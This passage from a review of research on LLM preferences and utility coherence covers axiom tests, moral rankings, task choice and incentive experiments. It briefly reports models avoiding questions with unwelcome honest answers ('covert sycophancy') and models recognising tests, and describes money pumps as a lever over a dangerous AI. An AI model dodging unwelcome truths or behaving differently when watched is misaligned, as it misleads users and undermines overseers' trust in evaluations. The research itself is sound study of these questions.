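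The method can therefore recover a utility function of the assumed form when a model has one, but this doesn't show that ordinary models do. The experiment also shows how quickly training can change a model's attitude to risk, since neither run took more than three hours. A forecast based on a model's β before such training would be useless afterwards.

### What reasoning changes

Buchanan and Foster's main results are for models that answered immediately. Tak and colleagues found that models complied with the axioms more when they reasoned before answering. Their study used the tests below and usually allowed "Indifferent" as an answer.

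| Axiom | Example | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow | The same answer in both orders |
| Transitivity | Three moral choices involving lies, silence and someone's death | No cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a chance of $30 with $10 otherwise | A single switch as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100 per cent |
| Independence | A 67 per cent chance of $30 or of $20, with $10 otherwise | The same preference as between the original options |

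The prompt in the continuity and independence tests told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so reasoning may have helped only with the arithmetic. The independence example is also too easy, because an agent with Allais's preferences would pass it. Such an agent would choose $30 over $20, and a 67 per cent chance of $30 over the same chance of $20, since neither pair offers a choice between a sure amount and a larger, risky one.

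A separate experiment is more informative because it gave the model no goal. Qwen-3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble whose average payoff ranged from 15 per cent below that sum to 15 per cent above it. When the model reasoned first, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff rose above the sure sum. If this pattern holds for larger differences, the model's utility for $50 is halfway between its utilities for $0 and $100.

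This is close to what expected utility theory describes, and it involves real trade-offs between the certainty of a payoff and its size. But it may occur either because the model's utility is proportional to the amount of money or because the model treats the question as an exercise in calculating averages. These explanations predict different choices when the average is hard to calculate or isn't the obvious thing to calculate.

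Qwen's attitude to risk also depended heavily on its persona. When prompted to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. In one moral question, the frightened persona preferred saving one person for certain to a gamble that would save either three people or five. No utility function that increases with the number of people saved can produce that choice, because even the gamble's worse outcome saves more people than the certain option.

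Reasoning helped less with Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, where they asked four of their open models to explain their thinking before choosing. The estimated β fell in two models and rose in the other two, so reasoning didn't consistently bring them closer to ignoring risk. The bias towards a position grew in all four, and in Qwen 3 8B it also changed direction. Together, the two papers suggest that reasoning makes choices more coherent mainly when arithmetic can settle them, and arithmetic can't settle a trade-off between return and risk.

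### Beliefs and costs in medical decisions

In most real decisions, nobody states the odds. A model may diagnose an illness because it thinks the patient probably has it, or because it treats a missed diagnosis as especially bad. The same ambiguity arose with the delivery drone that put a pizza in traffic. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) addressed it by asking models for their beliefs and decisions separately.

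The researchers gave four models descriptions of patients who might have structural heart disease, diabetes, or one of two childhood conditions. In one prompt, each model estimated the probability p that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred the decision. The researchers then looked for the penalties that best explained each model's decisions, given its own probabilities.

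Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness has a loss of 4, and deferring always has a loss of 0.5. If p is the probability of illness, diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of 1 − p and ruling it out has an expected loss of 4p. At p = 0.1, ruling it out is best, with an expected loss of 0.4. At p = 0.3, deferring is best, because diagnosing and ruling out have expected losses of 0.7 and 1.2. At p = 0.6, diagnosing is best, with an expected loss of 0.4. The ratios between the losses can be worked out from many decisions like these, but the overall scale is arbitrary, as with other utilities.

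Yamin and colleagues then counted how often the model chose the option with the lowest cost, first using the costs the model reported and then the fitted costs. They repeated this with the model's own probability written into the prompt, and fitted new costs to those decisions.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
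| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models' descriptions of their priorities were clearly a poor guide to their decisions. The fitted costs matched the decisions much better, but the comparison favors them because the researchers scored them on the same decisions used to fit them. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings. A set of costs that assigns a very low cost to deferring will match such a model but reveal little about how it weighs one error against another.

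The last column is harder to interpret than it looks, because reminding the models of the probabilities they had reported made them more decisive and raised the fitted cost of deferring. The reminder should have changed nothing if the models had already based their decisions on those probabilities. Either they didn't fully use the probabilities in their original decisions, or their priorities depend on whether the prompt contains a number. Random errors in the reported probabilities are unlikely to be the reason, since adding errors of about 10 per cent changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5 per cent.

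In the most useful part of the study, Yamin and colleagues tested whether the fitted costs could predict how much a new prompt would improve the model's decisions. In one test, the prompt specified which costs to use, and the researchers predicted the improvement by combining the new costs with the model's original probabilities. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements, so treating beliefs and costs as separate had some predictive value. In the other test, the prompt supplied an accurate probability for each patient, and the researchers predicted the improvement by keeping the original costs. This time the correlation was −0.26, meaning that actual improvements tended to be slightly smaller where the predicted ones were larger.

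Fitting new costs to the decisions made with accurate probabilities raised the correlation to 0.75. But this is an after-the-fact explanation, because it uses the same decisions it is supposed to predict. A utility function that fitted most of a model's choices under one prompt did not predict how those choices would change when an accurate probability was added.

### Must next-word predictors be exploitable?

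The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that these inconsistencies can't disappear entirely, even as models improve, because a language model chooses the words most likely to follow a text, whereas a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected value. He claims that any system that chooses by likelihood must have cyclic preferences and accept sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

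Goldstein assumes that an ideal model would be semantically coherent, meaning that the probabilities it gives to words reflect how likely the statements they express are to be true. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and each has a probability of 0.4. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked about A, 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B". If it always gives the most likely answer, it answers "no" to A, "no" to B and "yes" to "A or B". These answers contradict each other even though the probabilities are consistent. If the model instead draws each answer at random according to these probabilities, it still gives that combination 29 per cent of the time.

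The same thing can happen with forecasts. Suppose a model's estimate of the chance of rain is equally likely to be 40 or 60 per cent. In separate prompts, it might give a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. Someone who trusted both answers could pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't, and lose 20 cents whatever the weather.

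For preferences, Goldstein also assumes that the model is uncertain which preference the text will express. For example, a third of writers might rank tea first, then coffee, then juice. Another third might rank them coffee, juice, tea, and the rest juice, tea, coffee. Two thirds would then prefer tea to coffee, two thirds coffee to juice, and two thirds juice to tea. A model that gives the most likely answer to each question would have cyclic preferences, even though no writer does, and someone could use it as a money pump.

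But uncertainty doesn't always lead to a cycle. If 70 per cent of writers prefer tea to coffee and coffee to juice, the most likely answers will follow that ranking, whatever the other writers prefer. So even if every next-word predictor has a cycle somewhere, we still have to measure how common cycles are. They were rare in Mazeika and colleagues' most capable models and in most of Buchanan and Foster's. These results are consistent with Goldstein having identified a real source of incoherence, but they don't suggest that the incoherence is severe.

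Models that reason before choosing make the argument harder to apply. Such a model still produces one word at a time, but once it has written that a gamble pays $55 on average and the alternative pays $50, the next words of its answer may be nearly certain. Qwen-3-4B's sharp switch between sure sums and gambles is an example. But GPT-5 with high reasoning was perfectly consistent only when the prompt contained the probability. When it didn't, consistency was 74.6 per cent. A model that has to form its own estimate each time can still reach different conclusions on separate runs.

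Goldstein accepts that his results mainly concern separate prompts. Within a single conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and make later ones consistent with them. He suggests that we might then treat the conversation, rather than the underlying model, as the agent. On that view, a money pump would have to work on a model that can see all its earlier trades.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn reward, which raises a different difficulty for Goldstein's argument. In a footnote, he calls training on human approval irrelevant because the model still chooses words from a probability distribution. It does, but his argument also depends on what the probabilities mean. In a model trained only on text, a high probability for "tea" is a prediction that a writer would say "tea". After reinforcement learning, the probability may be high just because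 that answer earned more reward.

Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama by setting the odds directly rather than by reinforcement, but the models still chose their answers in the usual way. The models' word probabilities followed a utility function closely. One copy had no cycles in the triples tested, and the other had 5 in 120. At least for a narrow set of choices, this is evidence against the claim that word probabilities can't take the form that expected utility requires.

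Goldstein anticipates part of this reply. He says a model could have rational outputs if its word probabilities were not semantically coherent, but that this might make the probabilities much less accurate. Lower accuracy would matter less in a system we use to make choices than in one we use to make forecasts, because the probability of the word "tea" doesn't have to forecast anything when the system is choosing.

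He also sees a benefit in exploitability, since people might use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system. They would need to find a cycle in the system's preferences over things it controls and offer it each trade in a separate context, because a system with a record of its trades could detect that it was paying to get back what it had just given up.

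## Whether the ranking survives changes of wording, order and degree

Mazeika and colleagues' overall rankings stayed largely intact when the questions were translated or reworded. Later researchers, who also used hypothetical questions, looked more closely at individual choices, and several concluded that models are much less coherent than the original fit suggested. Some of the disagreement is about how the models behave, but much of it is about what should count as passing a coherence test.

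### Improving an option step by step

Someone who prefers a poor generator to a kayak should also prefer an excellent generator to the kayak. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a test on this idea in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original outcome in the middle. They kept the 100 ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, could reliably recover.

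They then compared every step with the same 30 statements, asking each question ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step. A win rate is the share of answers in which the model chose the ladder's option. The curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
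| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails because the model chose step 5 nine times out of twenty, having chosen step 4 ten times. Each model has 3,000 such curves. The researchers ran six models both with and without reasoning, and these are the shares of curves that passed:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
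|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The models mostly agreed with the ladders when they compared two steps directly. Without reasoning, the standard GPT-5.4 chose the better step 99 per cent of the time, but only 41.3 per cent of its curves passed. It can evidently tell that step 5 is better than step 4 and still choose step 4 more often than step 5 when each is paired with the same third option.

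The rule is so strict that a model whose true probabilities followed the passing curve above would fail more than half the time if the twenty answers were independent draws, because chance would usually produce a dip somewhere. But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, where a model nearly always repeats its answer to the same prompt, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. If all ten repeats agree, the twenty answers amount to two, one for each order, and a dip means that the model changed its answer in at least one order. Sampling noise therefore probably explains few of the failures.

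The models do better on more lenient measures. The researchers matched each observed curve with the closest steadily rising or falling one, which explained 93 per cent of the variation on average. The failing curve above would score 99.7 per cent on this measure. They also fitted a formula to 80 per cent of the pairs on each ladder and used it to predict the rest. Given one answer where the model chose the ladder's option and one where it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability of that choice 92 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when the step numbers were shuffled. So the models respond to improvements, but not reliably to each small one.

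A dip in the win rate can be consistent with a coherent ranking. If the rate falls from 100 to 75 per cent, the model still prefers both steps to the comparison statement, so there is no cycle. Even the Thurstonian model allows such dips. Suppose the comparison statement's utility has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, step 4's has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and step 5's has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.5. Step 5 has the higher mean utility but beats the statement 80 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for step 4. A fall from above 50 per cent to below it is more serious, because if the model also prefers step 5 to step 4, its preferences form a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues define ways of counting the larger reversals but give no figures for them, so their pass rates don't separate cycles from harmless dips.

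The rule also passes curves that are completely flat. This is reasonable when the comparison statement is far better than anything on the ladder, but it means a model can pass without responding to the steps. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and the smallest share of curves with a statistically reliable upward trend, 58 per cent.

### How much reasoning helps

Five of the six models passed more often when they reasoned, and the GPT-5.4 models gained most. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning did better than the standard GPT-5.4 without it, which Ajayi and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning matters more than size. Size also predicted performance poorly. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the standard model in both settings, and Ministral 3B, a very small model that doesn't reason, passed on 58.2 per cent of its curves, about as many as the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Mazeika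 and colleagues' finding that coherence rises with capability doesn't hold on this test.

It is less clear why reasoning helps. With reasoning on, the share of curves with a reliable upward trend fell in all six models, for example from 82 to 70 per cent in Mini. Since flat curves pass, some of the gain may come from models choosing the same side at every step. The pass rate would rise whether reasoning led a model to judge, correctly, that no generator, however good, makes up for a recession, or made it ignore the generator's quality.

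The reasoning runs also differed in other ways. The prompt told the models to take their time. The output limit was 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models and 3,000 for the other three.

Reasoning helped much more on some subjects than on others. Averaged over the models tested in each setting, the pass rate on ladders about life and species was 68 per cent without reasoning and 89 per cent with it. On ladders about personal freedom, it was 38 per cent without reasoning and 39 per cent with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people's writing contains real disagreement about freedom and religion, and that reasoning can't recover an order the model never learned. This fits the portfolio and money experiments, where reasoning helped mainly when there was something to work out. But there were only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion, so the pattern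 could easily come from a few oddly worded statements.

### Seven moral principles in two orders

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Each violation broke one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats and a woman sprays graffiti on a courthouse. They used six groups of seven violations, from the most serious to the least. They asked each model about all 21 pairs in each group, then asked again with the order of each pair reversed, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

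The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's scores for its first token, so they had to switch its reasoning off. A set fits an order weakly if some ranking of the seven violations agrees with the model's more likely answer on every pair. It fits firmly if each of those answers also has a probability of at least 90 per cent. The last column below comes from counting the cycles they list for the sets that failed.

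| Model | Sets that fit one order weakly, of 12 | Sets that fit one order firmly, of 12 | Cyclic triples, of 420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

Thirty-six of the 60 sets passed, whereas coin tosses would pass only about one set in 400. The test is strict because each set of seven violations contains 35 triples, and a single cyclic triple makes the whole set fail. Fewer than 2 per cent of all the triples were cyclic, compared with a quarter for coin tosses and about 2.5 per cent for GPT-4o in Mazeika and colleagues' original study. By this measure, these models were about as transitive as GPT-4o.

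The low number of firm fits is more informative. DeepSeek's preferences usually formed an order, but in every set at least one of the 21 had a probability below 90 per cent. A user who asks such a model to choose between two options it ranks closely will sometimes get the opposite of its usual answer.

Reversing the pairs changed the ranking, or the list of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. Some of these changes were tiny. In the most serious group, GPT-5.2 only swapped authority and sanctity, in fifth and sixth place. But in the fourth group, Grok ranked the physical care violation worst in one order and sixth of seven in the other, and most of the rest of its ranking also reversed.

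Both of Grok's rankings are transitive, but a habit of choosing by position can produce a transitive ranking without any moral judgement. If a researcher always presents pairs in the order of one fixed list and a model always chooses the first option, its choices will be transitive, with the list as its ranking. Reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking. A transitivity test that shows each pair in only one order can't detect this habit.

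### How averaging creates an order

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. Four of the five models then fitted a single order, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. On their own, these averages might suggest that the four models share a moral hierarchy.

Averaging sets of answers can produce an order that none of the sets has on its own. Suppose a model compares cruelty, cheating and disloyalty in two sets of questions.

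| Judgement | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty is worse than cheating | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cheating is worse than disloyalty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cruelty is worse than disloyalty | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In set 1, the model usually says that cruelty is worse than cheating, cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than cruelty. In set 2, its usual answers to all three comparisons are reversed. The averages rank cruelty worst, cheating second and disloyalty last, although the answers in each set form a cycle and so give no ranking.

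Averaging can also produce a cycle from two sets of answers that have none, so it doesn't always make a model look more consistent. But it does on another of Wasson and colleagues' tests. This test allows the model to have several rankings and draw one at random for each answer. The average of sets that pass always passes, and the average of sets that fail can pass too. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed, and Gemini's average passed although none of its 12 sets did.

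The Thurstonian model is one way of drawing rankings at random, so no Thurstonian scale could match every probability exactly in the other 47 sets. Some of these failures may be very small. If an AI model chooses x over y 99.9 per cent of the time, and y over z equally often, any mixture of rankings that matches those choices must put x over z at least 99.8 per cent of the time. An AI model that chooses x over z 99 per cent of the time therefore fails, although its preferences are very clear for most purposes.

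Wasson and colleagues slightly overstate the artefact when they write that the averaged rankings match none of the separate sets. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave for the fourth group of violations, in both orders. The claim is correct for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

Whether averaging is a mistake depends on what varies between the sets. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders of the same pair to cancel out a preference for one letter. Wasson and colleagues' averages also combine different violations. A woman throwing her cat across the room and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler both violate physical care, but a model can sensibly rank them differently against disloyalty. Human raters also judged the physical care violation more serious than the loyalty violation in every group, so the models' shared hierarchy may partly reflect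 how bad the examples were. Both kinds of average may poorly predict the answer a user gets, because the user asks about one case in one order.

### Judgements in dollars

A ranking shows which option is preferred but not by how much. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models are consistent about how much. Each model read a description of a person, such as a traveller who mainly wants a low fare, and judged how much that person would pay for flights, apartments or hotel rooms, so the answers weren't reports of the model's own preferences.

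The researchers asked for the same information in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that the traveller would pay up to $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B, and the tickets cost $300 and $350. She gains $100 from A and $150 from B, so a $50 rise in B's price would make her indifferent between them. The model should give that same $50 when asked directly how far B's price would have to change.

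None of the six models was consistent throughout. For five of them, no assignment of dollar values to the items could reproduce the average answers in any of the nine combinations of market and description. The sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed in four of the nine. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was about 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. The hotel rooms had unusually extreme ratings and prices, from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night.

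The direction of preference was more consistent than the amount. Models clearly favoured different options under the two methods in only 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. Breaking one comparison into many small ones made the amounts less consistent. When a change in floor area or travel time was split into 16 steps, the sum of GPT-OSS 120B's answers differed from its direct answer by an average of 36 per cent of the price, compared with 8 per cent for two steps.

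Some of the inconsistency may come from assuming that the traveller's gain is her value for the item minus its price. Someone with only $300 to spend can't pay more for a better room, however much she wants it. People are also inconsistent about what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so the results don't show that models are less consistent than the users they stand in for. The results are still a reason for caution about the exchange rates between lives, which depend on amounts as well as order.

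### General principles and detailed cases

A model may endorse a principle in general but abandon it in a particular case. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and compared the answers with the models' choices in detailed scenarios. For example, a model that endorsed a principle in nine of the ten wordings but followed it in half of the scenarios would have a shift of 0.4. The average shift was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

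These are large shifts, but many of the scenarios change more than the wording. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It then answered that a driverless car should swerve and hit one person to save five, but not that it should hit two. Gu and colleagues count the answer about hitting two as a deviation, although someone can consistently accept one death to save five and reject two.

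In a more worrying example, the researchers told the model that it was Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and asked whether he preferred a very attractive person who earns less or an average-looking person who earns more. It chose the more attractive person. When they changed Peter to Kate and switched the candidates' genders, it chose the higher earner, and explained the choice in terms of compatibility without mentioning gender. This is good evidence that gender affected the answer. But a model playing Kate may be guessing what Kate would want, so the example is weak evidence about the assistant persona's own preferences.

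The researchers wrote a small set of questions by hand, so the averages depend heavily on which scenarios they included. They also had to leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84 per cent of the general questions, even when told to choose.

### Letting a model decline to choose

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, made neutral answers part of the experiment. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. The models answered abstract questions about which of two values should take priority, and chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas from an existing collection. A language model had earlier identified the values behind each action. The paper calls these choices "revealed preferences", but nobody carries out the chosen actions, so they are stated preferences in the sense used here.

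When the models had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the agreement between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. The researchers then let the models answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and between 48 and 100 per cent of each model's answers were neutral. The rankings built from the remaining answers agreed much better with the forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Agreement also tended to be higher in more capable models, which was not the case when every answer was forced.

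This suggests that forced answers mix firm preferences with near-random ones, and that the firm preferences carry over better to detailed cases. But when models could abstain in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues discard neutral answers before building a ranking, so a model that abstains in nearly every dilemma gets a ranking based on the few it answered. A correlation near zero may therefore mean only that too few answers are left to rank 16 values, and it doesn't show that the model reverses its values in practice.

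The neutral answers don't establish incomplete preferences either. "Equal" may express indifference, which completeness allows. Someone who could rank any two specific cases might still sensibly answer "depends" to a general question about privacy and truthfulness. In a detailed dilemma, "depends" looks more like a preferential gap, but a developer may also have trained the model to avoid taking sides. Thornley's test of slightly improving one option could help separate these explanations, and ladders like those of Ajayi and colleagues would provide cases for it.

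Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting each model's own ranking of the values into its instructions and telling it to always follow the higher-ranked value. The choices of a few small models then agreed better with their rankings, but those of many others, including the Claude models, agreed less. The ranking a model gives in answer to abstract questions evidently does not always guide its choices in a dilemma, even when the prompt states that ranking.

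### Why the fixed list gave a better fit

The way researchers score the answers explains much of the gap between these results and the original fit. If its errors were spread evenly, a scale that predicts 92 per cent of individual choices would get all 21 choices right in only about 17 per cent of Wasson and colleagues' sets. Whole-set tests and long curves therefore produce high failure rates even when individual errors are rare. When Ajayi and colleagues scored single predictions instead, they also got about 92 per cent, but they fitted a new formula to every ladder, which is somewhat easier than fitting one scale to everything.

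How stable a ranking appears also depends on how close the options are. Mazeika and colleagues tested their scale on random pairs from a varied list, and many of those pairs, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, are easy to rank. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close by design, and so are moral violations of roughly equal severity. A model can rank the extremes reliably but be inconsistent about the options in between.

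Reasoning doesn't explain the gap, because both the original models and those tested by Wasson and colleagues answered without reasoning first. In most of the ladder experiments, reasoning raised the pass rate, so it tends to bring the results closer together.

Averaging over the two orders explains more, because it hides the changes that Wasson and colleagues found when they reversed the pairs. Little is lost when the ranking barely moves, as when GPT-5.2 swapped two neighbouring principles. But strict scoring can't account for Grok's reversal, since both of its rankings passed the weak test, and averaging would only replace them with a third ranking. For that group of violations, nobody could predict Grok's answer without knowing which option came first.

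## Whether the ranking affects what models do

So far, the fitted utilities have mostly predicted further answers of the kind they were fitted to. Forecasting a model's behavior requires knowing whether they also predict what it does when it chooses its work, plays a game, writes an essay or advises a user.

Letting a model answer in its own words is the smallest step away from a forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions and checked whether each model named the outcome with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so in over 60 per cent of cases. If a question had five candidate answers, guessing would succeed only 20 per cent of the time, so the ranking is probably not just a by-product of answering with a letter. But naming a favourite in a sentence doesn't commit a model to acting on it any more than choosing a letter does.

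### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten developers. Each model had to name its choice on the first line of its response and then start work on that task, so these choices are revealed preferences in the narrow sense.

In one experiment, the models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Half of the task types were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and half were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. A model might avoid all long tasks, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that needed about the same amount of output. Most models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability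 was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second result could be chance in so small a group.

Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but the models may be avoiding mistakes instead. A model that converts 160 temperatures without showing its working will probably get more of them wrong than one that converts 80, whereas a crossword clue can't be wrong in the same way. Repeating the temperature task after giving the models a calculator would help separate the two explanations.

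In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers wrote the rest, with a language model's help, to draw out the kind of text that models produce when they can write anything, usually a contemplative essay on a subject such as memory or attention. Nearly every model preferred these questions to the other kinds. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models.

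The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Wang and colleagues estimate this effect at −310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14 per cent of the time. They call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the question instead of flattering the asker. Their estimate depends on labels that the models themselves supplied, and the models disagreed quite a lot about which questions had unwelcome answers. The researchers also acknowledge that some other feature of these questions may explain the avoidance.

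An aversion like this has little effect on an ordinary chatbot, which answers one question at a time. It could matter more in an agent that decides what to work on. If it were asked to review a company's projects in any order, such an agent might leave the failing one until last.

The third experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks. The models tended to choose scientific and technical work over real estate. They began each task as if they would finish it, but the researchers cut them off after 300 tokens to save money.

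Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in more capable models. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. It weakened to −0.60 when they left out six models that strongly favored the first or the second option, and the rank correlation could then be due to chance. On the professional tasks, the correlation without such models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers prefer the figures for all 20 models, because a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the concern is whether someone could exploit the model. But if the trend arises mainly because weaker models pick by position more often, it doesn't show that values become more consistent as models improve.

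Many recent models can tell when they are being tested, which might change their choices. Wang and colleagues think this matters less here than in most tests, because it is hard to see what the "right" choice would be and because the model has to do the work either way. Their first reason is persuasive. The second comes from experimental economics, where real stakes encourage honest choices because people care what they end up with, but it is disputed whether a language model cares about having to sort 160 words.

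These experiments show that models have fairly stable habits in choosing tasks and act on them, at least to the point of starting the work. But these models ranked tasks they could do, whereas the models in Mazeika and colleagues' study ranked states of the world. A model can consistently choose to write metaphors without preferring a world that contains more of them.

### Playing for tokens

A model's choices can also affect someone else. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three mid-sized open models' answers to standard tests of generosity and environmental concern with their choices in games where acting on those concerns could cost them money.

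The researchers used 15 tests, many of them adapted from experiments on people, such as dividing a sum of money with someone else. In the games, the model and a scripted partner played for up to five rounds, with ten new tokens each per round. The prompt told the model what rule the partner would follow. For both the tests and the games, the researchers assumed that the model's utility, up to a fixed scale, was

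U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is what the model earns, Y is what its partner earns and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e measure how much the model cares about money, equality and the environment. The number a measures altruism. At 0 the model cares only about its own earnings, and at 0.5 it cares equally about both players'.

For all three models, a was about 0.5 in the tests but close to 0 in the games. Suppose that each token the model gives away brings back 0.4 tokens, a net loss of 0.6, and gives its partner 0.9. If a is 0.5, and we ignore equality and the environment, the gift is worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the model should give away all ten tokens. If a is 0, it should keep them all. The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games than in the tests.

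The last round of a game is most like a test, because no later round depends on it. Even in that round, all three models earned more for themselves in all three games than their test answers predicted.

One possible explanation is that the models played the games to win. A person who bankrupts her friends at Monopoly may still give generously to charity, and it would be odd to call either behaviour her true preference. If the same is true of AI models, a utility function fitted in one setting may predict behaviour only in similar settings. Abels and colleagues found some support for this, since a model fitted to choices in one game helped to predict choices in the others. However, they carried over the fitted decision habits, such as a tendency to repeat the last move, as well as the preferences, so the utility function alone may not explain the result.

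Explicit instructions had a much clearer effect. When the researchers gave the models personas with particular priorities, the weights they estimated from each game correlated with the intended weights at 0.87 to 0.92. Some estimates were still far from the intended weights. Models told to care only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. Their average estimated weight was 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but 0.42 in a game about a shared resource that players can exhaust. In the second game, restraint can also raise a player's own earnings, so concern for the environment may be harder to distinguish from self-interest.

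### Writing for a prize

The most direct test of motivation is to offer a model something it ranks highly and see whether it tries harder. Zhou and Ackerman ran this test on the seven models whose fitted utilities had predicted 94.4 per cent of their held-out choices.

The models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. According to each prompt, the text would compete against others, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Each model wrote each piece twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. On DeepSeek V3.2's list of animals, for instance, saving 60 humans came first and saving one jellyfish came last.

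A panel of three other language models then compared the two pieces. The judges didn't know what either prompt had offered, saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. They compared 8,400 pairs and found no winner in more than half. The researchers left out the ties and calculated how often the piece whose prompt offered the high-ranked outcome won. They ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt.

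| First version | Second version | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to try as hard as possible | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models wrote about equally well whichever outcome was at stake. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the high-ranked outcome, while the instruction to try hard reliably improved the writing in 25. At the top of the interval, the high-ranked outcome's win rate would be 3.6 percentage points above 50%, compared with 26.8 points for the instruction. So if the models did work harder for outcomes they preferred, the average effect was probably no more than about an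 eighth of the instruction's.

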